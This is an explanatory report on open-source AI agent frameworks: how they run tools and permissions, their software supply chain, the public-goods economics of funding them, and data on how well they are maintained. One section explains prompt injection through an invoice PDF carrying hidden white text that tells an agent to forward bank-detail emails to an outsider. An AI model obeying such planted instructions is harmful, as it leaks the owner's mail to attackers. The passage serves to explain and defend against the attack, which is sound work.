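# Open-source AI agent frameworks as public goods: governance, funding, maintenance and safety

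## What agent frameworks do and who depends on them

An AI agent is a large language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. An agent framework is the reusable software around the model. It supplies the loop, the connections to outside tools, the memory and the permissions, so that someone building an agent for bookkeeping or bug-fixing doesn't have to write those parts again. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found no widely accepted definition and defines frameworks similarly, as reusable infrastructure for building and running agents that plan, remember, use tools and act. Most of the well-known frameworks are open source, so anyone may use, change and redistribute the code without paying.

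The field is about four years old. LangChain began in late 2022 as a personal project of Harrison Chase, who wanted early language models to search the web, call other programs and query databases, according to 智东西's *估值一年翻倍！美国AI独角兽拿下20亿新融资* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's latest funding. AutoGPT followed in 2023. It had a model work through a user's goal step by step with little supervision, and it attracted wide attention, though it often got stuck repeating steps. In 2025 the model makers released their own software development kits (SDKs), including OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. OpenClaw came next, a personal agent that people run on their own machines and message through WhatsApp or Slack. It was called Clawdbot and then Moltbot until January 2026, when it changed its name after Anthropic raised concerns about the similarity to Claude, according to ClawBeat's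 *Why OpenClaw Hype Faded* (2026). Although OpenClaw is a finished product, this report includes it with the frameworks because so many people extend and copy it.

### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a small firm wants an agent to file the invoices that arrive by email. The developer writes a standing instruction to save each invoice under the supplier's name and then add a line to the ledger. The developer also supplies tools for reading mail, saving files and editing a spreadsheet. For each tool, the model receives only the name, the purpose and the inputs it takes. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. It outputs a structured request, other code performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

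1. An email arrives. The framework assembles a prompt from the standing instruction, the tool descriptions, any saved notes and the news of the email, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns a tool call. In the format of Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* this is a short block of data with the tool's name, an identifier and the inputs, here "read mail" and the number of the message.
3. The framework checks the inputs and the permissions, logs in to the mailbox, fetches the message and its attachment, adds the text to the conversation and calls the model again.
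4. The model, with the invoice now in front of it, requests that the attachment go into a folder named after the supplier. The framework saves the file and reports back.
5. The model requests a new row in the ledger, and the framework adds it.
6. The model returns ordinary text ("Filed the November invoice") and no tool call. That ends the loop.

One invoice took four calls to the model. Longer jobs take many more. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

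The framework has to manage memory because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Codex resends the entire conversation with each call, so the prompt grows with every step. Every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once, so when the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in. Bolin calls this compaction. The agent loses whatever the stand-in leaves out. If the owner said in the morning that any invoice above €5,000 needs a second look, that remark could be gone by the afternoon unless someone also put it in the standing instruction.

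Permissions determine which requests the framework will carry out. In Anthropic's own kit, as documented in *How the agent loop works*, a developer can list tools that run without asking and tools that never run, and leave the rest to wait for approval. The firm might let the agent read mail freely but require a click before it edits the ledger. The developer can also add hooks, small programs that inspect a tool call before it runs and can block it. When the framework refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Steps and spending are not capped unless the developer sets a limit.

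The framework also manages the mailbox password or access token. The model does not need to see it, because the framework or the tool's own code attaches it when the call is sent. This keeps the credential secret but does not protect the mailbox, since anyone who can get the model to request "read mail" gets the mail without learning the password.

According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the framework also saves a transcript of each session, including tool results, and lets add-ons alter those results before they are saved. If an invoice ends up in the wrong folder, this transcript is the main way to find out whether the model picked the wrong folder or the framework garbled the request. Such garbling does happen. OpenClaw's developers made sure that an identifier such as "00123" stays text when the framework repairs a malformed request, because a program that read it as a number would change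 it to 123, which identifies a different invoice.

### The software underneath

The framework is only one layer of the free software that the invoice passes through.

| Layer | Its part in the invoice task | A current open-source project |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Runs the loop, checks permissions, keeps the transcript | goose |
| Model gateway | Passes prompts to models from different companies through one common interface | LiteLLM |
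| Protocol | Fixes the format in which the agent and the mail tool exchange requests | Model Context Protocol (MCP) |
| Skill | Gives the model written instructions for a kind of task, often with scripts | Agent Skills, an open format for such add-ons |
| Registry | Lists or hosts the pieces so that others can find and install them | MCP Registry |

Of these, the protocol, MCP, has done the most to connect the others. Without a common standard, connecting ten frameworks to a hundred outside services would take up to a thousand separate connectors. With MCP, each framework and each service implements the standard once. A service's connector is called an MCP server. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025), the non-profit that now houses both MCP and goose, announced at its launch that developers had published more than 10,000 of these servers by December 2025 and that ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot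 and Claude all supported the protocol.

A connector is still somebody else's program, and the framework's protections may not cover it. Codex, for example, runs its own command tool inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. Tools from MCP servers run outside that sandbox and, as Bolin points out, have to enforce their own limits.

Developers often combine frameworks instead of picking one item per layer. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies the frameworks used in 1,575 agent projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, based on each project's own labels and list of required packages. Among the quarter of projects with the most stars (a star is a user's public bookmark), 96% combined two or more frameworks. A common pairing is LangChain to run the steps and LlamaIndex to search documents. Our invoice agent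 may well contain work by several teams that have never been in contact.

### How the software reaches its users

Each project keeps its code in a repository, a public store that also records every past change. An open-source licence in the repository lets everyone use, copy and modify the code, usually on the condition that they keep the copyright notice and accept that the code comes without a warranty. Anyone can submit a proposed change, called a pull request, and people called maintainers decide whether to accept it.

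Maintainers periodically issue a release, which is a numbered version of the software. An automated build system then runs the tests, bundles the code into a package and uploads it to a package registry, such as PyPI for Python. The build system proves that the upload comes from the project with a publishing token, a secret string that works much like a password. Anyone who steals a long-lived token can publish under the project's name, which is one way to start a supply-chain attack, where attackers reach people through software they already trust. PyPI also accepts tokens that the build system obtains for each release and that expire within minutes. Projects that use these tokens don't have to store a long-lived one, but they still have to protect the build system.

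A developer can install a framework with one command. The installer fetches the framework's dependencies, which are the other packages it needs, and then the packages those need in turn, so choosing one package may bring in dozens. Unless the developer pins the exact versions, the same command may install different code next month. But pinned packages don't receive security fixes automatically. Version conflicts are a routine nuisance even when nobody means harm, and Wang and colleagues trace roughly a quarter of developers' technical obstacles to them.

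Agent projects also change very fast. OpenClaw put out 106 releases in the 230 days before version 2.0. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) reports that version 2.0, released in August 2026, combined over 16,000 pull requests from 933 contributors, 569 of them newcomers, and included about half of all the changes the project had ever accepted. Probably no user reads through that much code before upgrading, so in practice people trust the maintainers and the build system.

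### Why an agent framework is riskier to get wrong

Ordinary software libraries also have dependencies, releases and bugs. A serious flaw in a library that extracts text from PDF files can let an attacker take over a machine. But such a library normally does one narrow task when the developer's code calls it, on the kind of input the developer expected. An agent framework holds passwords and access tokens, and it executes commands generated by a model that has just read text from strangers.

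That last point makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone places text where an agent will read it to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. In the invoice example, an attacker could send the firm a normal-looking PDF with a line, in white letters on a white page, that tells the assistant to forward every message about bank details to an outside address. A human reader won't see the line, but the framework extracts all the text and adds it to the conversation, so the model's prompt contains both the owner's instruction and the attacker's.

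The software tries to keep instructions separate from data by labeling them. In OpenAI's system, for instance, each part of the initial prompt carries a role, such as developer or user, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. But the model reads everything as one sequence of text and follows these labels only because it was trained to. The surrounding program can't enforce them the way a database can refuse to treat a customer's name as a command. Better training makes the model less likely to follow instructions hidden in data, but doesn't guarantee that it never will.

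A hidden line in an invoice can lead to stolen mail or an altered account number in the ledger if the agent reading it has access to a mailbox and a file system. Without credentials or tools, the agent could at worst produce a misleading summary of the invoice. The framework's permission system is the main safeguard, so a small error in it matters a great deal. In Anthropic's kit, a developer can write a rule that lets the agent run only commands beginning with a particular program's name. If a framework's code for matching such rules were slightly too loose, every agent relying on that code would be too permissive in the same way, and the people running those agents would have no reason to suspect it.

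Agent frameworks also fail when no one is attacking them. Zhu and colleagues classified 5,669 bug reports from five popular frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT). In 76% of the reports, the main symptom was that the software did the wrong thing rather than, for example, crashing, and 92% of the bugs surfaced while an agent was carrying out a task. Users notice a crash, but they may miss an invoice that an agent misfiled while reporting success. Because the study could count only errors that users had noticed and reported, such errors are probably more common than the figures suggest. The researchers excluded theoretical security warnings, so their figures are evidence about reliability, not about how easily an attacker could get in.

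### How large the shared stock is

The *Agentic AI Momentum Report* (Boysel, 2026), published by the Agentic AI Foundation in July, tracks 116 open-source projects. Boysel sorts them into five layers, broader than those in the table above: frameworks and infrastructure, agent capabilities, agent applications, foundations and protocols, and operations and safety. The 34 framework and infrastructure projects together have about 1.5 million GitHub stars and roughly 226,000 forks, which are separately developed copies. The agent applications layer has only 15 projects but more active contributors than any other layer, at 16,700.

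In December 2025, Wang and colleagues put the number of open-source agent frameworks at more than 100, with over 400,000 stars and 70,000 forks. Stars are a poor measure of how widely a framework is used. MetaGPT had 59,000 stars in July 2025 but only 119 dependent projects on GitHub, compared with 272,000 for LangChain. The number of dependents is a better measure of who would be affected if a framework broke, although many of LangChain's are surely abandoned experiments.

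MCP's recent growth is easier to see. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of its software development kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Automated build systems often download a package again on every run, so downloads far exceed the number of people using the kits. Use has also risen. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that tool calls through MCP by ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August. Most MCP servers get little of this traffic. *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (AgentMarketIndex, 2026) lists 78,140 servers, could measure installs for 24,806 of them, and attributes about 65% of those installs to ten servers.

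It is harder to say which organisations depend on the free software, because nobody has to register to use it. EconoTimes' *LangChain Secures $300 Million Series C at $3 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 organisations, including NVIDIA, Toyota and Salesforce, use LangSmith. This is only partial evidence, because LangSmith is LangChain's platform for building and managing agents, not the free framework. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 member organisations by October, among them Royal Bank of Canada, the Gates Foundation and Ant Group, though joining shows interest more than reliance. Bloomberg's chief technology officer, Shawn Edwards, expressed reliance more directly at the foundation's launch, when he described MCP as a connecting layer that the company's work on agents for finance requires.

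## Which parts of a framework are public goods

A public good is non-rivalrous and non-excludable. A good is non-rivalrous if one person's use leaves no less of it for others. For example, Bloomberg connects its agents through MCP without leaving less of it for other companies. A good is non-excludable if nobody can practically keep out people who haven't paid. A fishery open to all boats is non-excludable but rivalrous, because a fish that one crew catches is gone for the others. Economists call this a common-pool resource. When OpenClaw announced its foundation, it wrote that its donors were funding a public good, which is true of only some parts of a framework.

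| Part | Does use leave less for others? | Can anyone keep non-payers out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released code | No | No, the licence lets everyone copy it | Public good |
| Protocol specification | No | Not after publication | Public good |
| Maintainers' time | Yes | Only by turning away outside requests | Common-pool resource |
| Security review | The reviewer's hours, yes; the finding, no | Yes, while the finding stays private | Public good after publication |
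| Registry moderation | The moderators' hours, yes; a clean registry, no | Yes, the operator can require accounts or bar uploaders | Mixed, usually run as a public good |
| Name and publishing rights | Yes, one body controls them at a time | Yes, through trademarks and publishing tokens | Private good |
| Hosted services and paid features | Somewhat, since servers have limits | Yes, with a login | Ordinary paid product |

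The code is a public good only as a finished release. As Scattered Thoughts' *Working in public* points out, a project under active development is a common-pool resource, because its developers can add only a limited number of features and give limited support. The same is true of a protocol. MCP is better than non-rival, since each company that adopts it makes it more useful to the others, but revising the specification still takes a few people's working time.

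A security finding can be a public or a private good. If the reviewer publishes it with a fix, every user gains, but a firm can also patch its own copy and tell no one. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, describe two companies, iDefense and TippingPoint, that bought reports of previously unknown flaws and disclosed them to the vendor and to their own paying customers at the same time, so that those customers could update their firewalls before anyone else.

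The name is the least open part of an open project. Anyone may fork the code, but other software refers to the original by name, so whoever starts the fork has to persuade the developers of all that software to switch. *Learning from Open Source Communities* (Chokshi and Eghbal, 2022) discusses this difficulty at some length.

### Why a worthwhile fix can go unmade

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should provide. For an ordinary good, such as a laptop, each buyer compares the price with his or her own benefit. But everyone benefits from the same unit of a public good, so the benefits have to be added up. With n users, the next unit is worth providing as long as

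MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ > MC,

where MB is what each user gains from that unit and MC is what it costs.

Suppose a framework has a fault that would cost $100,000 to fix, and each of the 1,000 firms using the framework would gain $500 from the fix. Together they would gain $500,000, five times the cost. A firm that paid for the fix alone, however, would lose $99,500. If every firm contributed $100, each would come out $400 ahead, but each would do better still by keeping its $100 and letting the other 999 pay. Nobody can make payment a condition of getting the fixed code, because it is free to everyone. Firms don't have to be unusually selfish to free ride in this way.

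Varian derives a similar result for the reliability of computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. Let P be the probability that the system works, which rises with its users' total effort, though each extra unit adds less. Suppose each of n identical users values a working system at 1 and gives up 1 for each unit of effort they contribute. The best total effort for the group satisfies n × P′ = 1, where P′ is the extra reliability from one more unit. Users who decide separately stop at P′ = 1. This second condition doesn't depend on n, so a framework with ten thousand users would get no more voluntary effort than one with ten, although the best level for its users is far higher.

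*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, starts from the observation that people free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts. Many people write free software because they enjoy it or want the reputation. But enjoyment explains why people write new features better than it explains why they are still fixing bugs in the fourth year.

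Self-interest alone can also get the fix made. Suppose that one of the 1,000 firms gains $150,000 from the fix instead of $500. It pays the $100,000, keeps a net gain of $50,000, and the other 999 firms receive $499,500 in benefits for free. Mancur Olson, in his 1965 book on collective action, called a group with such a member "privileged". But the large firm decides which fix gets made. Suppose a second fix also costs $100,000 and is worth $40,000 to the large firm and $2,000 to each of the others. It is worth about three times as much in total as the first, but nobody makes it because no single firm would gain enough to cover the cost.

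In Varian's model, when reliability depends on total effort, the user with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and everyone else free-rides. That user may well be the wrong person for the job. A maintainer who knows the code might fix a fault in a day but gain little from it, while a bank with a great deal at stake might need a month. In the model the bank does the work, but in practice it could pay the maintainer to do it. This is a good argument for sponsorship even when somebody would have fixed the fault anyway.

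### Features and security follow different rules

Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that contributions often don't add up the way the examples so far have assumed. Sometimes the best single contribution decides how much of the good everyone gets, and sometimes the worst one does. Anderson and Moore illustrate this with a medieval city. If each family guards its own stretch of wall, the laziest family determines whether the city survives a siege. If champions settle the war by single combat, only the best knight matters. In a war of attrition, the sum of everyone's effort matters.

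Most features of an agent framework are best-shot goods, meaning that their value to users depends on the best version anyone builds. Users need one good connector to a given database, and worse ones add nothing. Hirshleifer expects free riding to be at its worst for such goods, because everyone can wait for someone else to build them. With enough users, though, someone usually needs a feature enough to justify building it. OpenClaw 2.0 had 933 contributors, which gives little reason to think that features are in short supply.

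Security is a mixture:

- A sandbox is close to a best-shot good. One well-designed sandbox, once published, can protect every framework that adopts it.
- Testing depends on total effort, as Anderson and Moore note, because each extra tester may catch something that the others missed.
- Writing the code is a weakest-link task, since the most careless programmer can introduce the flaw that lets an attacker in. Anderson and Moore conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer, better programmers.

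An open framework can't follow the second half of that advice, because it doesn't choose who writes the skills and connectors that people attach to it. The invoice agent from earlier might run on an excellent framework and still lose the firm's mail through a skill that a stranger wrote in an afternoon. If one skill author in a hundred is careless, an agent with five skills by different authors has about a 5% chance of including a careless author's work. With fifty skills, the chance is about 40%. Varian finds more generally that adding people makes a system more reliable when their efforts add up, and less reliable when reliability depends on the weakest effort.

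This is puzzling because Hirshleifer finds that shortfalls are milder for weakest-link goods than for other public goods, and in Varian's model identical users reach exactly the right level of effort without coordination. People can't rely on each other's effort, because if my stretch of wall is the low one, your extra bricks don't help me. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the predictions in the laboratory and found the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods.

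But skill authors and framework users aren't all alike, and the one who cares least sets the level of care for all. Varian's players also each lose something when the system fails, whereas someone whose skill is installed by thousands of strangers may lose nothing. Someone who expects others to take little care has no reason to take more himself, so a group can get stuck at any level of care, including none. People also don't know how much care is enough. In *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) ran experiments in which a group had to reach an uncertain threshold. The uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule, because the others couldn't make up for one person's low contribution.

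More money for the best-run project therefore does little for security if the weak point is elsewhere. Varian recommends setting a minimum standard of care for weakest-link systems and making anyone who falls below it pay for the resulting failure. Users can also reduce their risk by installing fewer skills.

### The scarce resource is attention

Maintainers' time is the part of a framework that can run out, and Elinor Ostrom, who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people share such resources. She looked at fisheries, forests and farmland that their users had managed successfully without selling them off or handing them to the state. The researcher Nadia Asparouhova, who previously wrote as Nadia Eghbal, applies Ostrom's findings to open source. In *An alternate ending to the tragedy of the commons*, she picks out three conditions for success, which are clear boundaries around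 the community, rules that fit local circumstances, and monitoring with enforcement. The newsletter The Pull Request adds that the members decide and enforce the rules, and that penalties start small. These conditions depend on people who know each other and expect to stay, since a fisherman who will be in the same harbour in ten years has reasons to behave that a visitor lacks.

Eghbal argues that people have misidentified the commons. In her book *Working in Public*, as quoted in a reader's summary, *notes on eghbal working in public* (2020), she writes that "what the commons actually manages is not code but attention." Downloads take nothing from maintainers, but every question, bug report and proposed change uses up some of their attention. She calls a contribution extractive if reviewing it takes more effort than the contribution is worth. Danco (2020), in *Making is Show Business now*,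 describes the result as an upside-down tragedy of the commons, in which the grass is unlimited and the herdsmen's visits wear out the farmer.

On this view, a project can suffer from having too many contributors. Eghbal sorts projects by whether their users and contributors are growing. Those she calls clubs have many contributors relative to users, federations such as Linux have many of both, and stadiums have one or two developers and a huge number of users. She told Chokshi that Ostrom's conditions fit clubs well, but that the idea of a commons largely fails to describe stadiums, because anyone can come in and ask for something.

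OpenClaw doesn't fit neatly into one category. It has enough contributors to count as a federation, but most of those who worked on version 2.0 were newcomers. If few of them return, the project is closer to a stadium, with a core team reviewing code from a large number of one-time contributors. AI adds to the core team's load because producing a plausible-looking contribution now takes almost no effort. Carter and Hermansen (2026) report in *Open Source and the Future of AI* that maintainers already receive large numbers of AI-generated pull requests that lack a human developer's judgment.

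Eghbal argues that software can be public without being participatory. Anyone may use the code, but the maintainers restrict who can open issues or propose changes, which makes their attention less like a common-pool resource and more like a club good. Maintainers can also charge for their attention. Scattered Thoughts gives the example of SQLite, a database whose code is free and whose developers sell their time. Both approaches are risky for a framework that handles passwords, because someone the project turns away could have found a security flaw.

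### What the shared code is worth

The best-known estimate of the value of open-source software comes from a 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. According to *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (Whitacre, 2024), they estimated from the amount of code that it would cost $4.15 billion to pay programmers to write again, once, the widely used packages that existed at the end of 2020. They then multiplied the cost of each package by the number of companies using it, as if each company had to write its own copy, and got $8.8 trillion. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so the researchers concluded that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much without open source.

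The larger figure is about 2,100 times the smaller one. Given the method, that ratio is roughly the average number of companies sharing a package, weighted by what the package cost to write, which makes it a good measure of non-rivalry. It isn't evidence of a shortage, because the gap would be just as wide if every one of these packages had ample funding. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless treats the gap as a sign of a stark imbalance and a risk that too little software gets made.

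Whitacre, who worked for the software company Sentry at the time, objects that no such world would exist. If free packages vanished, he argues, a vendor would write each one once and sell it to everybody. An appendix to the working paper gives an alternative estimate based on this scenario. On his reading it comes to $177 million, in which case companies would spend almost nothing extra. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 50,000, almost entirely because they make different assumptions about what companies would do without free packages. Neither should carry much weight in an argument about how much to spend on frameworks.

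Both also leave out a good deal. Osborne and colleagues note that COCOMO, the standard cost model behind such valuations, ignores maintenance and a project's history, and that contributions other than code are hard to measure. A snapshot from 2020 also contains no modern agent frameworks. And as AI makes code cheaper to write, replacement cost is becoming a worse guide to value. If rewriting a package costs a tenth of what it used to, the method values the package at a tenth as much, even though its users are no worse off. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) argues that free code alone doesn't meet a customer's needs, because someone still has to choose it, adapt it, verify it and keep it working. A valuation based on lines of code omits those costs, which matter most for a framework.

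### Do the sponsors solve the problem?

There may be no shortage of free agent frameworks to explain, because companies that sell models or rent out computers gain from giving frameworks away. An agent calls a model over and over, so every new user of a framework is a potential customer for those companies. Osborne and colleagues observe that private companies have been the largest funders of open source, which is unusual for a public good, and that they release code to win adoption, attract outside contributions or cut into a competitor's market share. One organisation in *What to share, when, and where* (2022) built a replacement for an expensive supplier's product and released it for free as leverage in price negotiations. Emery, Lim and Ye estimate in *The Private Value of Open-Source Innovation* (2024) that the open-source projects of listed American firms are worth nearly $25 billion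 to the firms themselves, an average of $842,000 per project.

This is what Olson called a privileged group, here with several large members, and the description seems broadly right for the main frameworks. OpenClaw's partners include OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent. Such companies also pay for more than features. Tencent has assigned full-time maintainers to security, stability and the ClawHub registry, and OpenAI has supplied a security tool.

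Still, a company that supports a framework in order to sell something else will care most about the work that helps sell it. It has little reason to keep a competitor's model working smoothly, maintain a small dependency that customers don't know about, or review a hobbyist's connector. Security can also conflict with sales. Anderson and Moore argue that a company trying to make its platform dominant tends to neglect security early on, because it needs outside developers to build for the platform and strict rules make that harder. Buyers can't easily tell whether software is secure, so they don't reward security. Carter and Hermansen's account of an industry forum in February 2026 fits this pattern. Security experts there warned that the protocols agents use to communicate with each other had almost no authentication or encryption, while developers were giving agents access to email.

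So the sponsors probably prevent a general shortage of frameworks, but they leave gaps in unglamorous work spread across many small projects. Under weakest-link conditions, those gaps can undo some of what the sponsors paid for.

### Costs to people who never installed it

Samuelson's sum usually covers the users of a good, but a framework's faults can also hurt people who don't use it. Anderson and Moore compare insecure machines on the internet to air pollution, since the owner doesn't bear the full consequences. They cite Varian's 2000 observation that a person might well spend $20 to stop a virus from wiping his own hard disk, but not to stop it from using his computer to attack somebody else. Likewise, an attacker who hijacks a firm's invoice agent may use it to send convincing fake bills to the firm's customers.

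Suppose the $100,000 fix in the earlier example is worth only $50 to each of the 1,000 firms but would save their customers $200,000 in fraud. The fix is clearly worth making, but the firms would gain only $50,000 between them, so they would turn it down even if they overcame free riding completely and acted as one. Non-rivalry also increases the harm, because a faulty release can be copied as freely as a good one.

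## How durable the projects are

A framework that nobody maintains is still free to copy, but it soon stops being very useful, because model companies and outside services change their interfaces and people keep finding security flaws. Anyone who builds on a framework therefore depends on somebody still fixing it years later. *MALTA* (2026), which proposes a way to score how well a project is maintained, cites earlier research in which most project failures occurred within just under four years. LangChain, one of the oldest agent frameworks, reached that age only in 2026, so almost no five-year record exists to test a forecast against.

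### Stars and head counts

The most detailed evidence comes from *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which follows 15 open-source frameworks from their creation to March 2026. The data cover 808,042 stars, 73,997 pull requests and 86,241 commits (saved changes to the code). Excluding automated accounts, 12,594 people contributed code.

AutoGPT gained 111,967 of its stars in April 2023 alone, when demonstrations of it spread on social media. LangChain gained about 3,000 a month for 41 months. To see how much of this looked like ordinary interest, the researchers checked each star for three warning signs:

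- The account was at most seven days old when it gave the star.
- All five of the profile fields they checked were blank.
- The project received at least 50 stars in the same clock hour.

They flagged any star with two or more of these signs. The share of flagged stars exceeded 5%, roughly the background level on GitHub, in only three projects: Langflow (27.7%), AutoGPT (16.8%) and OpenAI's Agents SDK (5.9%).

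Flagged stars aren't necessarily fraudulent, and the two high figures probably have different causes. Only 4,655 of AutoGPT's stars came from new accounts, so at least 26,000 of its 30,655 flagged stars came from older accounts with blank profiles that starred it during a rush, as one would expect when a demonstration goes viral. Langflow had few such rushes, and at least 93% of its flagged stars came from new accounts with blank profiles, which is harder to explain innocently. Zhang and colleagues point to the publicity around IBM's purchase of Langflow's parent company and leave open whether somebody also inflated the count.

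They prefer to count code contributors per 1,000 stars. Pydantic AI has the most, at 42.3, followed by LangChain at 41.2. AutoGPT has 9.4, and MetaGPT has the fewest of the 15, at 3.9. Leaving out the flagged stars would raise AutoGPT to 11.3 and Langflow from 4.8 to 6.7, but would not change the ranking.

The ratio is a good test of hype but a poor test of how well a project is maintained, because gaining stars worsens a project's score even if it loses no maintainers. AutoGPT scores badly because it has so many stars, yet its 1,716 contributors are the second-largest group in the study.

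The sample also has survivorship bias, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose frameworks that were still prominent in early 2026, so projects that launched and failed within a year are mostly missing. The figures therefore probably make the field look healthier than it is. They also can't show whether a high ratio protects a project, because that would require comparing the surviving projects with those that failed.

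### Who comes back

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many early contributors returned. They defined an early contributor as someone who first contributed within 180 days of the project's creation, and counted that person as returning if they contributed again within the following year. On average, more than half never returned. Those who hadn't returned after 90 days rarely came back later.

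| Framework | Early contributors | Share who returned | Share with signs of working for the project's parent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 80 | 69% (within 150 days) | 58% |
| Semantic Kernel | 210 | 68% | 42% |
| Pydantic AI | 33 | 64% | 15% |
| LangChain | 569 | about 45% | 1% |
| AutoGPT | 431 | under 35% | 1% |

The two projects with the highest return rates, both Microsoft's, also had the most employees among their early contributors. Employees return because it is their job, and they stop when their employer reassigns them. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point, and they consider LangChain's 45% return rate more impressive because employees account for so little of it. They suggest that LangChain's contributors return because their own products depend on it.

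That is plausible, and it would sustain maintenance more reliably than enthusiasm would. But LangChain's early contributors joined in its first six months, when it was a personal project or had only just stopped being one, so there were hardly any LangChain employees to count. Those figures are therefore weak evidence of who does the work now, and one more commit within a year is a low threshold for continued involvement.

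### People or shares of the work

Boysel comes closer to answering that question in the Agentic AI Foundation's July report. For each project, he finds the smallest number of contributors who together made at least half of all contributions, counting organisations and individuals separately. He then divides their combined share by their number to get a risk score. A project scores 80 if one organisation made 80% of the contributions, and 13 if four organisations together made 52%.

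By this measure, a single organisation dominates each of these projects: LangChain, the database Milvus, the workflow tool Prefect, Hugging Face's Transformers library, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the model gateway LiteLLM. Contributions to Pydantic AI, goose and the coding agent Cline are more evenly spread.

So LangChain looks broad in one study and like a single company's project in the other. Both can be right, because Zhang and colleagues count people and Boysel counts shares of the work. Suppose 1,000 people have contributed to a framework with 25,000 stars:

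| Group | People | Changes each | Total changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees of one company | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Volunteers who came back once | 440 | 2 | 880 |
| Volunteers who never came back | 550 | 1 | 550 |

This framework has 40 contributors per 1,000 stars, 45% of them returned, and 99% of them work for someone other than the company. On these figures it closely resembles LangChain. But the company made 2,000 of the 3,430 changes (58%), so a single organisation accounts for more than half. If the company moved its ten employees to another product, the project would lose only 1% of its contributors but the source of 58% of its changes. It would probably also lose the people who review everyone else's changes.

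The share of the work is the better figure for a user worried about upkeep. It is still crude, because a corrected typo and a rewritten permission system can each count as one contribution.

Boysel also reports health scores from LFX Insights, the Linux Foundation's analytics platform, for popularity, contributors, development and security. A score above 80% is generally strong, and one below 60% may be a concern. Frameworks and infrastructure average 97% for popularity and 74% for development. Agent applications have the lowest development score, 58%, although their maintainers are the most responsive overall, resolving issues (bug reports and requests) in about two weeks and merging pull requests in about two days. Operations and safety projects have the highest security score, 91%, but also a sizeable backlog of unpatched flaws, and Boysel notes that following good procedures is different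 from fixing flaws quickly.

His governance grades also need careful reading. They record whether a project passes the governance and legal checks in a baseline from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A pass means that the project has written its rules down, but a company that does most of the work may still be the only one able to change them. LangChain and Transformers pass in full, although one organisation does most of the work on each. OpenHands and Mastra have many outside contributors but incomplete governance documents. OpenAI's Agents SDK and LiteLLM do poorly on both outside contributions and governance documents.

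The foundation also has a conflict of interest, because it is grading projects that it hosts. Boysel names MCP, goose and AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, as examples of well-spread contributions, and he recommends that other important projects consider joining the foundation. The conflict doesn't necessarily make the contribution counts wrong, since outsiders could check them against public records. But the foundation was only seven months old at the time, so its projects may have had several strong contributors before they joined.

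### What happened to AutoGen and Semantic Kernel

In October 2025 Microsoft announced that it would merge its two agent frameworks, Semantic Kernel and AutoGen, into a new one called Microsoft Agent Framework. Microsoft aimed Semantic Kernel at businesses, while AutoGen was a research project that had popularised applications in which several agents talk to one another. Microsoft's *AutoGen Update* reports 98 releases and 559 contributors in AutoGen's first two years. A year earlier, Microsoft's *Clarification Regarding AutoGen Forks* had mentioned "more than 20 Microsoft folks" working on it full-time or part-time. Microsoft could decide on its own to stop developing AutoGen, regardless of the size of the outside community.

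Both frameworks went into maintenance mode, which normally means the maintainers fix serious bugs and security flaws but add no features. Microsoft promised such fixes for Semantic Kernel for at least one year after the new framework left preview, and for as long as a substantial number of developers still used Semantic Kernel. Version 1.0 of the new framework came out on 3 April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), so the one-year minimum lasts until April 2027. Microsoft made a similar promise to AutoGen's users but gave no date. The project's page (Microsoft, *AutoGen*) later described AutoGen as "community managed going forward", which is a weaker commitment.

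According to Microsoft's migration guide, developers moving from AutoGen to the new framework will find the basic pieces familiar but have to declare their tools differently and rebuild any multi-agent setup. AutoGen's teams broadcast each message to every agent, whereas the new framework sends it along paths the developer defines in advance.

Some easily missed defaults have also changed. An AutoGen assistant stopped after one round of tool calls by default, but the new agent keeps calling tools until it has a final answer. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent had relied on the old stop to check each invoice before the agent edited the ledger. After a careless migration, the agent would read the email, save the file and edit the ledger in one run. The new agent also needs a session to keep the conversation between runs, which the old one did not.

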